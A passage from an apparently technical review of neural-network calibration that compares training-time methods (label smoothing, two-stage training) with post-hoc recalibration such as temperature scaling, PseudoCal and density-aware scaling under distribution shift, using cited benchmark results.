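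Unlike label smoothing, a calibration loss can raise confidence as well as lower it, depending on the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. But once a network classifies every training image correctly, perfect calibration on those images means a confidence of 1, so the calibration loss pushes confidence up, as cross-entropy does. *Towards unbiased calibration using meta regularization* (2024) avoids this by alternating two loops. The inner loop trains the classifier with focal loss on the training set. The outer loop trains a second network on validation data to choose $\gamma$ for each image from the classifier's internal features, with a smooth version of ECE as its objective.

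### Training the final layer on a different schedule

Overconfidence can also come from training all the layers together. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, propose two-stage training, which keeps the ordinary loss:

1. Train the whole network with cross-entropy.
2. Freeze the layers that extract features from the image.
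3. Replace the classification layers with new, randomly initialised ones, and train only those on the same data, again with cross-entropy.

In a variational version, the second stage also adds random noise to the features just before the final layer and pulls them towards a normal distribution. The noise trains the classifier to assign nearby features to the same class.

Two-stage training lowered the ECE of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 0.059 to 0.022, with accuracy unchanged at about 92.5%. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.071. The new classification layers had a different structure from the old ones, so Jordahn and Olmos also trained that structure in a single stage. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.067, which indicates that the improvement came from the two-stage schedule rather than the new structure.

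Jordahn and Olmos suggest that in ordinary training, the feature layers can move images arbitrarily far from the boundaries between classes, which raises confidence without improving accuracy. A classifier trained on frozen features cannot do this. Early stopping may also explain part of the effect, because the second stage reached its best validation loss after only 1.2 epochs on average. Jordahn and Olmos point out that the NLL fell on the training data too, from 0.104 to 0.057 on CIFAR-10, which would be odd if the method only prevented overfitting. But temperature scaling alone lowered it to 0.063, so most of the fall could come from rescaling the logits.

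Two-stage training also had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in these tests, but the temperature scaling baseline looks weak. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.152, while Müller and colleagues reached 0.021 using temperature scaling on a different network.

Khodaverdian, Banzuzi and Deckenbach (2025) replicated most of the results in *A Reproducibility Study of Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers*, with a slight deviation on CIFAR-100. They improved calibration further by using focal loss in the first stage, and also by combining the method with label smoothing or a penalty on large weights. The schedule therefore doesn't achieve everything that the modified losses do.

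Kalampalikis and colleagues train everything in one stage but update the part they treat as the calibrator more slowly. In the simplest version, the calibrator is the network's own final layer. With $\theta$ for the weights of the other layers, $\phi$ for those of the final layer and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy on a batch of training images, each step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\lambda_f\nabla_\theta\,\ell,\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\lambda_c\nabla_\phi\,\ell,\qquad \lambda_c<\lambda_f.$$

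For their main network, a ResNet-101, $\lambda_f$ was 0.001, and $\lambda_c$ was 20 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and 100 times smaller on CIFAR-100. They motivate the rule as a game in which the calibrator leads and the rest of the network responds. But both updates use the same loss on the same images, so the method amounts to ordinary training in which the final layer learns more slowly. Any stationary point of this method is also a stationary point of ordinary training, so the benefit must come from the path training takes and where it stops.

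The jointly trained network differs from the ordinary one in more than the final layer's learning rate. The ordinary network used a learning rate of 0.0001 in every layer. The jointly trained network started at ten times that rate in most layers, and its rates fell by a factor of ten every ten epochs, so its weights would hardly have changed after the first few dozen of its 300 epochs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 65.0% with ordinary training and 70.5% with joint training, and NLL was 2.98 and 1.08 respectively. At least some of the improvement in NLL reflects better recognition of the images, and the different learning rates could account for part of the improvement.

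### Lowering confidence and recognising hard inputs

Suppose an ordinary network gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99 and a label-smoothed one gives every prediction 0.91. If both are right 97% of the time, the ordinary network is overconfident by 0.02 and the smoothed one is underconfident by 0.06. If a distribution shift cuts their accuracy to 80%, both are overconfident, by 0.19 and 0.11. The smoothed network has the smaller gap whenever accuracy is below 95%, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions. Subtracting 0.08 from the ordinary network's confidence after training would have the same effect.

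A network that recognises hard inputs would give them lower confidence than easy ones, as the split model in the previous section does. The modified losses add little incentive to do this. In the table of loss-minimising confidences, every column rises with the true probability, so all four losses would rank the inputs the same way. If real networks rank them differently, the cause must be side effects of training, such as the tighter clusters under label smoothing.

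These side effects can be harmful. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested how well confidence separates a network's usual images from images of unrelated things. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen usual image receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so chance level is 50%.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Label smoothing, 0.1 | Slower final layer |
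|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.8% | 80.6% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 72.2% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 74.4% | 68.5% |

Lowering every confidence by the same rule would leave these figures unchanged, because they depend only on how the images rank by confidence. Label smoothing therefore made the ranking worse on SVHN and CIFAR-10. In similar tests by Jordahn and Olmos, two-stage training gave slightly worse separation on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but better separation on CIFAR-100. Unrelated images are an extreme case, and a network that handles them badly may still rank corrupted images of familiar objects well.

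Müller and colleagues found another sign that label smoothing discards information when they trained small networks to imitate the outputs of larger ones. This technique, called distillation, works because the larger network's outputs show how much an image resembles each of the wrong classes. On handwritten digits, a large network trained with label smoothing had a lower error than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%). But the small network that imitated it had a higher error (0.91% against 0.74%), because the smoothed logits had lost much of the information about which wrong classes an image resembled.

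Some recent methods try to keep or restore the separation between confidence values. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) finds that a variant of label smoothing brought these values closer together on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. Its method therefore uses two losses in training, one for calibration and one meant to lower refinement error.

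## What post-hoc recalibration fits, and how it fails when inputs change

Engineers often fit a post-hoc correction on only a few thousand labelled images and then leave it unchanged, whatever inputs arrive later. For a task with $K$ classes and a vector of logits $z$, the three classic corrections are:

| Method | Correction | Fitted numbers | Minimised on the calibration set | Can the predicted class change? |
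|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$ | 1 | NLL | No |
| Matrix scaling | $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz+b)$ | $K^2+K$ | NLL | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function of each probability | Depends on the data | Squared error | Usually |

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling as a calibration method. A temperature $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it. Setting the derivative of the NLL to zero shows what the fitted temperature achieves:

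$$\frac1n\sum_i z_{i,y_i}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \hat q_{ik}\,z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is what that average would be if the recalibrated probabilities $\hat q$ were correct. A single temperature can only make these two averages equal, so it doesn't guarantee calibration at each level of confidence. In practice, temperature scaling often comes close. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues lowered ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 using 5,000 calibration images.

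Matrix scaling fits 110 parameters for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred, where it badly overfits the calibration set. But its offsets $b$ can correct for a change in how common each class is, which a temperature can't. In the mammography example, a probability of 50% at the training set's rate of cancer became about 8% at the lower screening rate. An offset can make this correction by subtracting about 2.4 from the gap between the malignant and benign logits for every image. A temperature leaves a gap of zero at zero, so 50% stays at 50%. The offset suits only the screening rate and would be wrong again at a clinic where cancer is more common.

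Isotonic regression assumes only that the correction never gives a higher input a lower output. For Model A's ten predictions from the ECE example, it changes the confidence of the wrong prediction at 0.55 to 0 and that of the other nine, seven of which were right, to 0.78. Those nine had confidences from 0.60 to 0.95, so the correction discards information about how they differed. The output of 0 is also dangerous, because the NLL becomes infinite if a prediction with that confidence turns out to be right. With thousands of examples the steps are much finer, but both problems can persist.

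For more than two classes, the usual approach is to fit one isotonic function per class and rescale the results to sum to one. This can change which class has the highest predicted probability.

### The best corrections on familiar data

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of corrections in *CalArena*, using nearly 2,000 experiments that each paired a trained model with a dataset of images or tabular records. They ranked the corrections mainly by how much they lowered the Brier score on test data. A correction can't reduce refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and a correction that destroys information scores worse for it.

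With two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration performed best. All three feed a simple function of the model's log probabilities into a logistic curve and fit only two or three parameters. Platt scaling, for example, multiplies the logit by one parameter and adds another.

Structured matrix scaling, which adds penalties to matrix scaling to prevent overfitting, did best with several classes, but ImageNet's thousand classes were too many for it. The best method on ImageNet was ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the temperature-scaled probabilities, the raw probabilities and a uniform distribution. It lowered the Brier score by 0.0042 on average, compared with 0.0032 for plain temperature scaling. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class, raised the Brier score by 0.0146 and the NLL by 4.6.

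The ranking would have been very different under ECE. On the two-class tasks from the largest collection of tabular data, a method that sorts probabilities into bins with equal numbers of predictions had the best average ECE of the 20 entries but the worst Brier score.

Berta and colleagues fitted and tested every correction on data from the same dataset, with no shifted test sets. Their rankings are a good guide to which correction to use while the inputs stay the same, but they don't show which one works best when the inputs change.

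### A fixed temperature after accuracy drops

Suppose a two-class network gives every ordinary image a confidence of 0.95 and is right 85% of the time. The gap between its logits is $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$. A confidence of 0.85 requires a gap of $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$, so the fitted temperature is $2.94/1.73=1.70$.

Then the camera starts to produce blurred images. Accuracy falls to 0.65, and the logit gap shrinks to 2.20, which gives a raw confidence of 0.90. Dividing by the old temperature reduces the gap to 1.29 and the confidence to 0.78. The network is overconfident by 0.25 without the correction and by 0.13 with it. A temperature of about 3.5 would calibrate the blurred images, but fitting it would require labels for some of them.

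In this example, temperature scaling no longer calibrates the network but is still better than nothing. Ovadia and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs in 2019, in an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. Their main tests were:

| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | LeNet, a small convolutional network | Rotated or displaced digits |
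| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at five strengths |
| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | The same corruptions |
| Newsgroup posts | LSTM, a network for text | Posts on topics absent from training |
| Criteo ad clicks | Network with three hidden layers | Random replacement of categorical values |

They compared seven methods. Two used an ordinary network, one with temperature scaling and one without. An ensemble averaged the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starts. Dropout averaged many predictions from one network, switching off random units each time. Stochastic variational inference learned a distribution over the network's weights instead of a single value for each. The last two applied dropout or variational inference to the final layer only.

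The seven methods did not include label smoothing, entropy regularisation or focal loss, so we can't tell from the study whether networks trained with these losses stay better calibrated under shift. Dropout regularises training, but the tested version also averages predictions at test time, so its results don't isolate the effect of regularisation.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, temperature scaling had a low ECE under slight corruption, but its ECE rose substantially as the corruption grew. It was still clearly better than no correction, but ensembles and dropout tended to do better. Ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under heavy corruption. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no similar benefit, which suggests that the ensembles' advantage was not due to size alone. Training five networks was enough to get most of that advantage.

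Temperature scaling did less well on other data. On rotated and displaced digits, nearly every method except the ordinary network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. On the newsgroup posts, it did not noticeably raise the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar topics. On the ad data, it had a worse Brier score than no correction. Predicting clicks is a two-class task, so a temperature can't change the order of the outputs or their refinement error, which means the correction must have made calibration worse.

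An overconfident network like the one in the blurred-camera example can't explain that result, because its temperature is above 1 and lowers confidence, which helps when accuracy falls. A temperature below 1 could explain it, because it would have raised confidence just before accuracy dropped. Ovadia and colleagues trained the ad models for one pass through the data, so the ordinary network may never have become overconfident, but this is only a guess.

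### Newer networks that start out underconfident

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated and that their calibration worsened less under shift than that of older classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that calibration had changed again in the next generation and that recalibration could now do harm.

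They took six networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The older group was ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the Swin Transformer. The group they call current-generation was ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, designs from 2022 and 2023 that were pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. The division isn't perfectly clean, since the ViT also had this pretraining.

Hekler and colleagues fitted four corrections on a random tenth of ImageNet's validation images: temperature scaling, ensemble temperature scaling, isotonic regression and smooth curves called splines. They then tested the unchanged corrections on the other nine tenths and on three shifted datasets. ImageNet-C contains images altered by 19 types of corruption at five severities. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs collected by following the original procedure. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered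 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so any comparison on that set puts the ResNet at a disadvantage.

On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT. Temperature scaling largely fixed the miscalibration, lowering the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT.

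Isotonic regression and splines reached an even lower ECE than temperature scaling on these images. Isotonic regression did poorly on ImageNet in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, but the two studies used different versions of it and different main measures. Hekler and colleagues fitted a single increasing function to the pooled probabilities of all classes, which preserves the predicted class and uses far more data to fit each step than a thousand separate functions would.

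Before recalibration, the older networks' ECE was between 0.016 and 0.051 higher on ImageNet-V2 than on ordinary images, while the newer networks' ECE was between 0.022 and 0.037 lower. The newer networks' ECE also fell on ImageNet-C as the corruption became more severe. These networks were underconfident on ordinary images, and their additional errors on shifted images brought their accuracy closer to their confidence. The lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that their probabilities were better at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones.

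Recalibrating the newer networks helped less as the shift grew, and then made calibration worse. All four corrections helped these networks on ordinary images and under mild corruption. At the two highest corruption severities, all four increased EVA's ECE, with temperature scaling raising it by 0.018 and 0.034. Recalibration also increased EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, a much milder shift. For ConvNeXt, recalibration still helped considerably on ImageNet-V2 but made calibration worse on ImageNet-A.

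Recalibration still helped ResNet and the ViT on both of these sets, though less on ImageNet-A. It hardly changed the Swin Transformer's calibration on any of the data. The more flexible corrections also lost their advantage as the shift grew. On the ViT at the highest severity, both temperature methods beat isotonic regression and splines.

### Why the benefit reverses

Correcting an underconfident network sharpens its predictions. Suppose another two-class network gives ordinary images a confidence of 0.75 and is right 85% of the time. Its fitted temperature is $\ln(0.75/0.25)/\ln(0.85/0.15)=0.63$, and dividing by 0.63 makes every logit about 58% larger. The table shows the effect of that temperature on images of decreasing quality. In the gap columns, a positive number means overconfidence.

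| Images | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Raw gap | Recalibrated confidence | Recalibrated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Slightly degraded | 0.80 | 0.73 | −0.07 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| Degraded | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Badly degraded | 0.65 | 0.68 | +0.03 | 0.77 | +0.12 |

Both confidences fall more slowly than accuracy. The raw confidence starts below accuracy, so the shift at first brings the two closer together. The recalibrated confidence starts level with accuracy, so it becomes too high as soon as accuracy falls faster. On the worst images, the right temperature would be about 1.2, which softens predictions instead of sharpening them.

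When every input has the same confidence, sharpening helps only while accuracy stays above the midpoint between the raw and recalibrated confidences. Sharpening can therefore start to do harm while the raw network is still underconfident, as it is on the degraded images in the third row. This probably explains why Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, although its raw predictions stayed underconfident even under severe shift. The remaining underconfidence may have been smaller than half the correction.

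An overconfident network doesn't have this problem when a shift lowers its accuracy more than its confidence. Softening its predictions still moves them in the right direction, even if not far enough, which fits the continued gains for ResNet and the ViT. But even after a harmful correction, the newer networks had a lower ECE than these older ones under severe shift, so the reversal isn't a reason to prefer the older networks.

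Hekler and colleagues list the architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible reasons the newer networks are underconfident, but they did not establish the cause. Label smoothing, a form of regularisation, lowers confidence, so these networks may in effect have already had some training for calibration. If so, the reversal is a case where leaving such a network alone works better than recalibrating it on source data. But the experiment compared whole training recipes, so it doesn't show how much any one factor contributed.

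Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT to four medical imaging tasks: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three. The two temperature methods were the most reliable.

Hekler and colleagues then applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, some specific to the clinic, such as black corners or writing on the picture. This time ECE rose along with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the newer networks' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly the pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs, rather than from their architecture.

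The age of a model's design is therefore a poor guide to whether recalibration will backfire. The fitted temperature is a better guide, and fitting it requires only source data. A temperature below 1 means that recalibration raises the model's confidence, which makes calibration worse if accuracy later falls far enough.

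## Recalibration that uses information about the shift

In the blurred-camera example, temperature scaling fell short because the calibration set contained only sharp images. Engineers who know something about the future images can fit a better correction. The methods differ mainly in the data they require. Some need no target data, while others need labelled data from several sources, such as a group of hospitals, or unlabelled images from the target.

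### Harder calibration sets

The simplest approach is to damage the calibration images before fitting the correction. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, added random noise to each image at one of ten strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy fell in equal steps to chance level. They tested the corrections on rotated, sheared, zoomed and displaced CIFAR-10 images, and on ImageNet images with standard corruptions, some of which are noise.

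With temperature scaling, the noisy calibration set lowered the average ECE of a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 from 0.158 to 0.053. But for a VGG19 on ImageNet, ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.093, and for a ResNet-50 it hardly changed.

The method can make calibration worse on some images, as the blurred-camera example shows. If half the calibration images were blurred, the fitted temperature would be about 2.2 instead of 1.70. The network's overconfidence on blurred images would fall from 0.13 to 0.08, but it would become underconfident by 0.06 on sharp ones. If the calibration images were more damaged than the test images, the network would be underconfident on most test images, which may have happened to the VGG19 on ImageNet.

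Outlier exposure doesn't require a guess about the kind of damage. It adds images that have nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz and colleagues combine it with temperature scaling as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled images unrelated to the task, about one for every ten calibration images. They used photographs of textures, even for medical tasks.
2. Label each outlier with a probability of $1/K$ for every one of the $K$ classes.
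3. Add the outliers to the ordinary calibration set.
4. Choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on the combined set.

With $\hat q(T)$ for the probabilities after division by $T$, the last step is

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\Bigl[-\sum_{i\in\mathrm{cal}}\log\hat q_{i,y_i}(T)-\sum_{j\in\mathrm{out}}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat q_{jk}(T)\Bigr].$$

An outlier's loss always falls as the temperature rises, because a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer to uniform. Adding outliers can therefore only raise the fitted temperature, and it rises more when the network is more confident about them. If the blurred-camera network gave outliers a confidence of 0.90, the temperature would rise from 1.70 to 1.85. At a confidence of 0.99, it would rise to 2.2, the same as with a half-blurred calibration set.

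The outliers thus test how overconfident the network is on strange inputs, but the correction also applies to familiar inputs and can leave the network underconfident on them. This fits the finding by Roschewitz and colleagues that outlier exposure improved calibration under natural shifts but sometimes made it considerably worse on familiar data.

### A separate temperature for each image

A correction can avoid this trade-off if it softens only the predictions that look unreliable. In energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon (2024) proposed in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, the temperature depends on the overall size of an image's logits, summarised by the energy:

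$$F(z)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

Suppose a two-class network gives one image logits of 10 and 8 and another logits of 2 and 0. Its confidence is 0.88 for both, so ordinary temperature scaling gives them the same adjusted confidence. Their energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so a correction that uses energy can give them different temperatures. If low energy is typical of correct predictions, the correction should reduce confidence less for the first image.

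To apply this, one first fits an ordinary temperature $T_0$. One then fits a bell curve $P_1$ to the energies of correctly classified calibration images, and another, $P_2$, to those of misclassified images and outliers. The temperature for a new image is

$$T(z)=T_0-\theta_1P_1(F(z))+\theta_2P_2(F(z)),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ minimise the squared error on the calibration images and outliers. The target for each outlier is a vector of zeros. No set of probabilities can match it, but the uniform one comes closest, so the outliers again push confidence down.

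Density-aware calibration needs neither outliers nor damaged images. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, start from the idea that a network is less reliable on images unlike those it was trained on. For several layers of the network, they measure the distance $s_l(x)$ from an image's features to those of its $k$-th nearest training image, with $k=50$ on CIFAR-10. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances:

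$$S(x)=w_0+\sum_l w_l\,s_l(x),\qquad w_l\geq 0$$

The method fits the weights by minimizing squared error on the ordinary calibration set. Because the weights on the distances can't be negative, a larger distance never raises confidence. One can then apply a standard correction such as temperature scaling. The method relies on the assumption that distance and error are related in the same way for more distant images as for familiar ones.

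The table gives some of their results as average ECE over undamaged images and five severities of corruption.

| Data and network | Raw probabilities | Temperature scaling | Density-aware, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M (a large pretrained ResNet) | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
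| ImageNet, ViT-B | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.038 |

For ViT-B, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse, and the density-aware version only reversed that change. Combining the density-aware method with ensemble temperature scaling did somewhat better, with an ECE of 0.033. Combining it with a more flexible correction raised the DenseNet's ECE from 0.110 to 0.150, so the method doesn't always help, even on corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues found mixed results on natural shifts.

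The fitted weights on the logits were never large. This supports the earlier conclusion that a network's internal features contain information about difficulty that its outputs lack.

Test-time augmentation alters the image to detect signs that it is difficult to classify. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, make four copies of each test image with small random flips, rotations, zooms, warps and changes in brightness. They average the logits of the original and the four copies, then apply a correction fitted on unaltered calibration images. If a two-class network gives every version a logit gap of 3, the average is 3 and the confidence before correction is 0.95. If the gaps are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 1 and the confidence before correction is 0.73.

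Hekler, Brinker and Buettner found that this averaging consistently improved calibration under shift, including on corrupted CIFAR images and on skin lesion images from New York and Sydney, which were absent from the training data. On skin images like those in the training data, it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% and lowered the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.193, but ECE rose from 0.027 to 0.033. The lower Brier score therefore reflects more accurate classification rather than better top-label calibration. The method also requires five passes through the network for each image.

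### Calibration data from several sources

Labelled data from several hospitals or cameras show how the right temperature varies in practice. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, began by fitting one temperature to all the corruptions in ImageNet-C together. The network was then well calibrated on the pooled images but much worse on individual corruptions, like the classifier that looked calibrated only when two hospitals' patients were combined. Their alternative has three steps:

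1. Fit a separate temperature for each source, or domain.
2. Label every calibration image with its domain's temperature, and fit a linear regression that predicts this number from the features in the network's penultimate layer.
3. For a new image, predict a temperature from its features and divide its logits by it.

The third step doesn't require knowing which domain the image comes from. Yu and colleagues calibrated the method on microscope images of cells from four experiments and tested it on images from 14 others. For a ResNet-50, average ECE on the unseen experiments was 0.262 without correction, 0.138 with a single temperature and 0.053 with their method. Both corrections used the same calibration images, so the improvement over a single temperature came from keeping track of the domains, not from extra data.

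The improvement was much smaller when there was less miscalibration to correct. For a Vision Transformer on unseen ImageNet-C corruptions, the three figures were 0.041, 0.040 and 0.039. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work when a new domain resembles one or more known domains or is a mixture of them. That would not include a hospital with an entirely different kind of scanner.

### Reweighting source images

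Unlabelled images from the target show directly which inputs have become more common. Importance weighting uses them to make the labelled source data resemble the target. Let $w(x)$ again be how many times more common an input is in the target than in the source. Under covariate shift, the average loss on the target equals a weighted average on the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(X,Y)]=\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)]$$

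Fitting a temperature to the weighted source images would therefore give the right temperature for the target if the weights were known exactly and the calibration set were very large. In practice, one has to estimate the weights, for example by training a second classifier to tell source images from target images.

Large weights make the result unstable. Suppose hard inputs make up 1% of the source and 75% of the target. Each hard input then gets a weight of 75, and each easy one about 0.25. A calibration set of 1,000 images contains about ten hard ones, which together receive three quarters of the total weight. Changing whether the network got just one of them right would move its estimated target accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. A standard measure of the effective sample size is

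$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which here is about 18. If some target inputs never occur in the source, as when photographs give way to pencil sketches, their weights are infinite, and no reweighting of the photographs can represent them.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes a way to prepare a model for many targets by keeping it calibrated under a class of weightings. The calibration guarantee carries over to a new target if some weighting in that class approximates the true weights well. Fitting the model therefore requires no target images, but someone still has to choose a class broad enough to cover the shift.

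### Making a calibration set from target images

PseudoCal needs no source data and no weights. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, build a labelled calibration set out of the unlabelled target images. They can't simply use the network's predictions as labels, because the network would then appear to be always right, and the best temperature would be close to zero. Instead, they blend pairs of target images with different predicted classes:

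$$x'=0.65\,x_i+0.35\,x_j$$

The blend takes its label from the network's prediction for $x_i$, the image with the larger share. The method then fits an ordinary temperature to the network's outputs on the blends. The network usually gives a blend this label if $x_i$ is far from the boundary between classes, and often gives it a different one if $x_i$ is close to the boundary. Real errors also tend to occur near the boundary, so the blends can have a similar mix of right and wrong predictions to the real target data, even when many individual labels are wrong.

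PseudoCal is likely to fail if the network makes many errors far from any decision boundary. The network's predictions on blends of those images would still match the images' wrong labels, so the estimated accuracy would be too high. But Hu and colleagues found that PseudoCal improved calibration substantially even for a network with only 30% accuracy on the target data.

They compared it with two importance-weighting methods, CPCS and TransCal, on networks that had already been trained using unlabelled target images. ATDOC and BNM are two methods for that training. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs, and DomainNet is a larger collection of the same kind. The table gives average ECE.

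| Data and training | None | Temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal | PseudoCal | Temperature fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ATDOC | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.118 | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Office-Home, BNM | 0.268 | 0.194 | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.022 |
| DomainNet, BNM | 0.243 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

TransCal was the best method without target labels in the last row, but it was worse than no correction in the first row. PseudoCal was more dependable, although its ECE with BNM was still several times what was achievable with target labels. That gap comes from PseudoCal's estimate of the temperature rather than from temperature scaling itself, since the target-label results in the last column also use a single temperature.

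### Training for expectation consistency

Target images can also guide the training of the network. Dong and colleagues turned their condition for calibration to survive covariate shift into a training loss. They first add a second output to the network, which estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the main prediction is correct. They train it on labelled source images while keeping the shared features fixed. The loss then sorts source and target images into bins by confidence and compares the average estimates in each bin:

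$$L=\sum_j w_j\,\bigl|\bar q_{s,j}-\bar q_{t,j}\bigr|$$

Here $\bar q_{s,j}$ and $\bar q_{t,j}$ are the average estimates for source and target images in bin $j$, and $w_j$ is the share of target images in that bin. Soft bins, like those described earlier for ECE, make the loss differentiable. Training minimises cross-entropy plus a multiple of this loss.

With accurate estimates of $q$, the loss would be 0.20 for the pooled model from the earlier example and zero for the split model. Unlike a calibration loss on source data, this loss directly penalises giving easy and hard inputs the same confidence when their proportions differ between source and target.

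Small training batches pose a practical difficulty. With batches of 100 and, say, 15 bins, a bin holds only about seven images from each side. Random noise then makes the averages differ even when there is no real difference, and taking absolute values stops these differences from cancelling out over many batches. Dong and colleagues therefore keep running estimates of the averages from batch to batch.

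The loss depends heavily on the second output, which is trained on source labels but also applied to target images. If this output overestimates the network's accuracy on target images, the loss can be small while the network remains badly overconfident.

### Results on handwritten digits and house numbers

Dong and colleagues tested the loss on three collections of digits: MNIST (handwritten), USPS (from the post) and SVHN (house numbers in photographs). Each served in turn as the target, with the other two combined as the source. The table gives average ECE over ten runs for three of their nine combinations of target and network. "Soft ECE loss" is the differentiable calibration loss of Karandikar and colleagues. Distributionally robust learning is another training method that uses estimates of how common each input is in the target.

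| Method | When it acts | Target data used | SVHN, LeNet-5 | MNIST, LeNet-5 | USPS, ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | – | None | 0.619 | 0.273 | 0.091 |
| Soft ECE loss | Training | None | 0.622 | 0.278 | 0.093 |
| Temperature scaling | Afterwards | None | 0.613 | 0.277 | 0.091 |
| TransCal | Afterwards | Unlabelled images | 0.637 | 0.269 | 0.084 |
| PseudoCal | Afterwards | Unlabelled images | 0.524 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
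| Distributionally robust learning | Training | Unlabelled images | 0.237 | 0.223 | 0.080 |
| Expectation consistency loss | Training | Unlabelled images | 0.215 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Soft ECE loss with target labels | Training | Labelled images | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.022 |

With source data alone, neither the soft ECE loss nor temperature scaling made any real difference on SVHN. Every large improvement in the table came from a method that used target images. Information about the target therefore mattered more here than whether calibration happened during or after training.

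Unlabelled images weren't always enough, though. TransCal used them and did slightly worse on SVHN than no correction. Even the expectation consistency loss left an ECE of 0.215, about twenty times the ECE with target labels.

Most of its improvement on SVHN came from lower confidence, since accuracy rose by only 1.65 percentage points compared with ordinary training. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have fallen by about 0.39.

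The source-only training methods in these experiments were all calibration losses. Dong and colleagues didn't test label smoothing or entropy regularisation, so the results don't show that every kind of source-only training would have failed.

Among the methods that used unlabelled images, the two training methods did far better than the rest on SVHN, where the shift was largest. On USPS with a ResNet-20, PseudoCal had the lowest ECE, 0.050 against 0.053, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. PseudoCal also came much closer to the training methods on a far larger task than it did on SVHN. For a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches, it lowered ECE from 0.558 to 0.157, compared with 0.129 for the expectation consistency loss and 0.537 for ordinary temperature scaling. PseudoCal needs only target images and a trained network, whereas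 the expectation consistency loss requires the source data and another round of training.

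## The evidence that training has the advantage under shift

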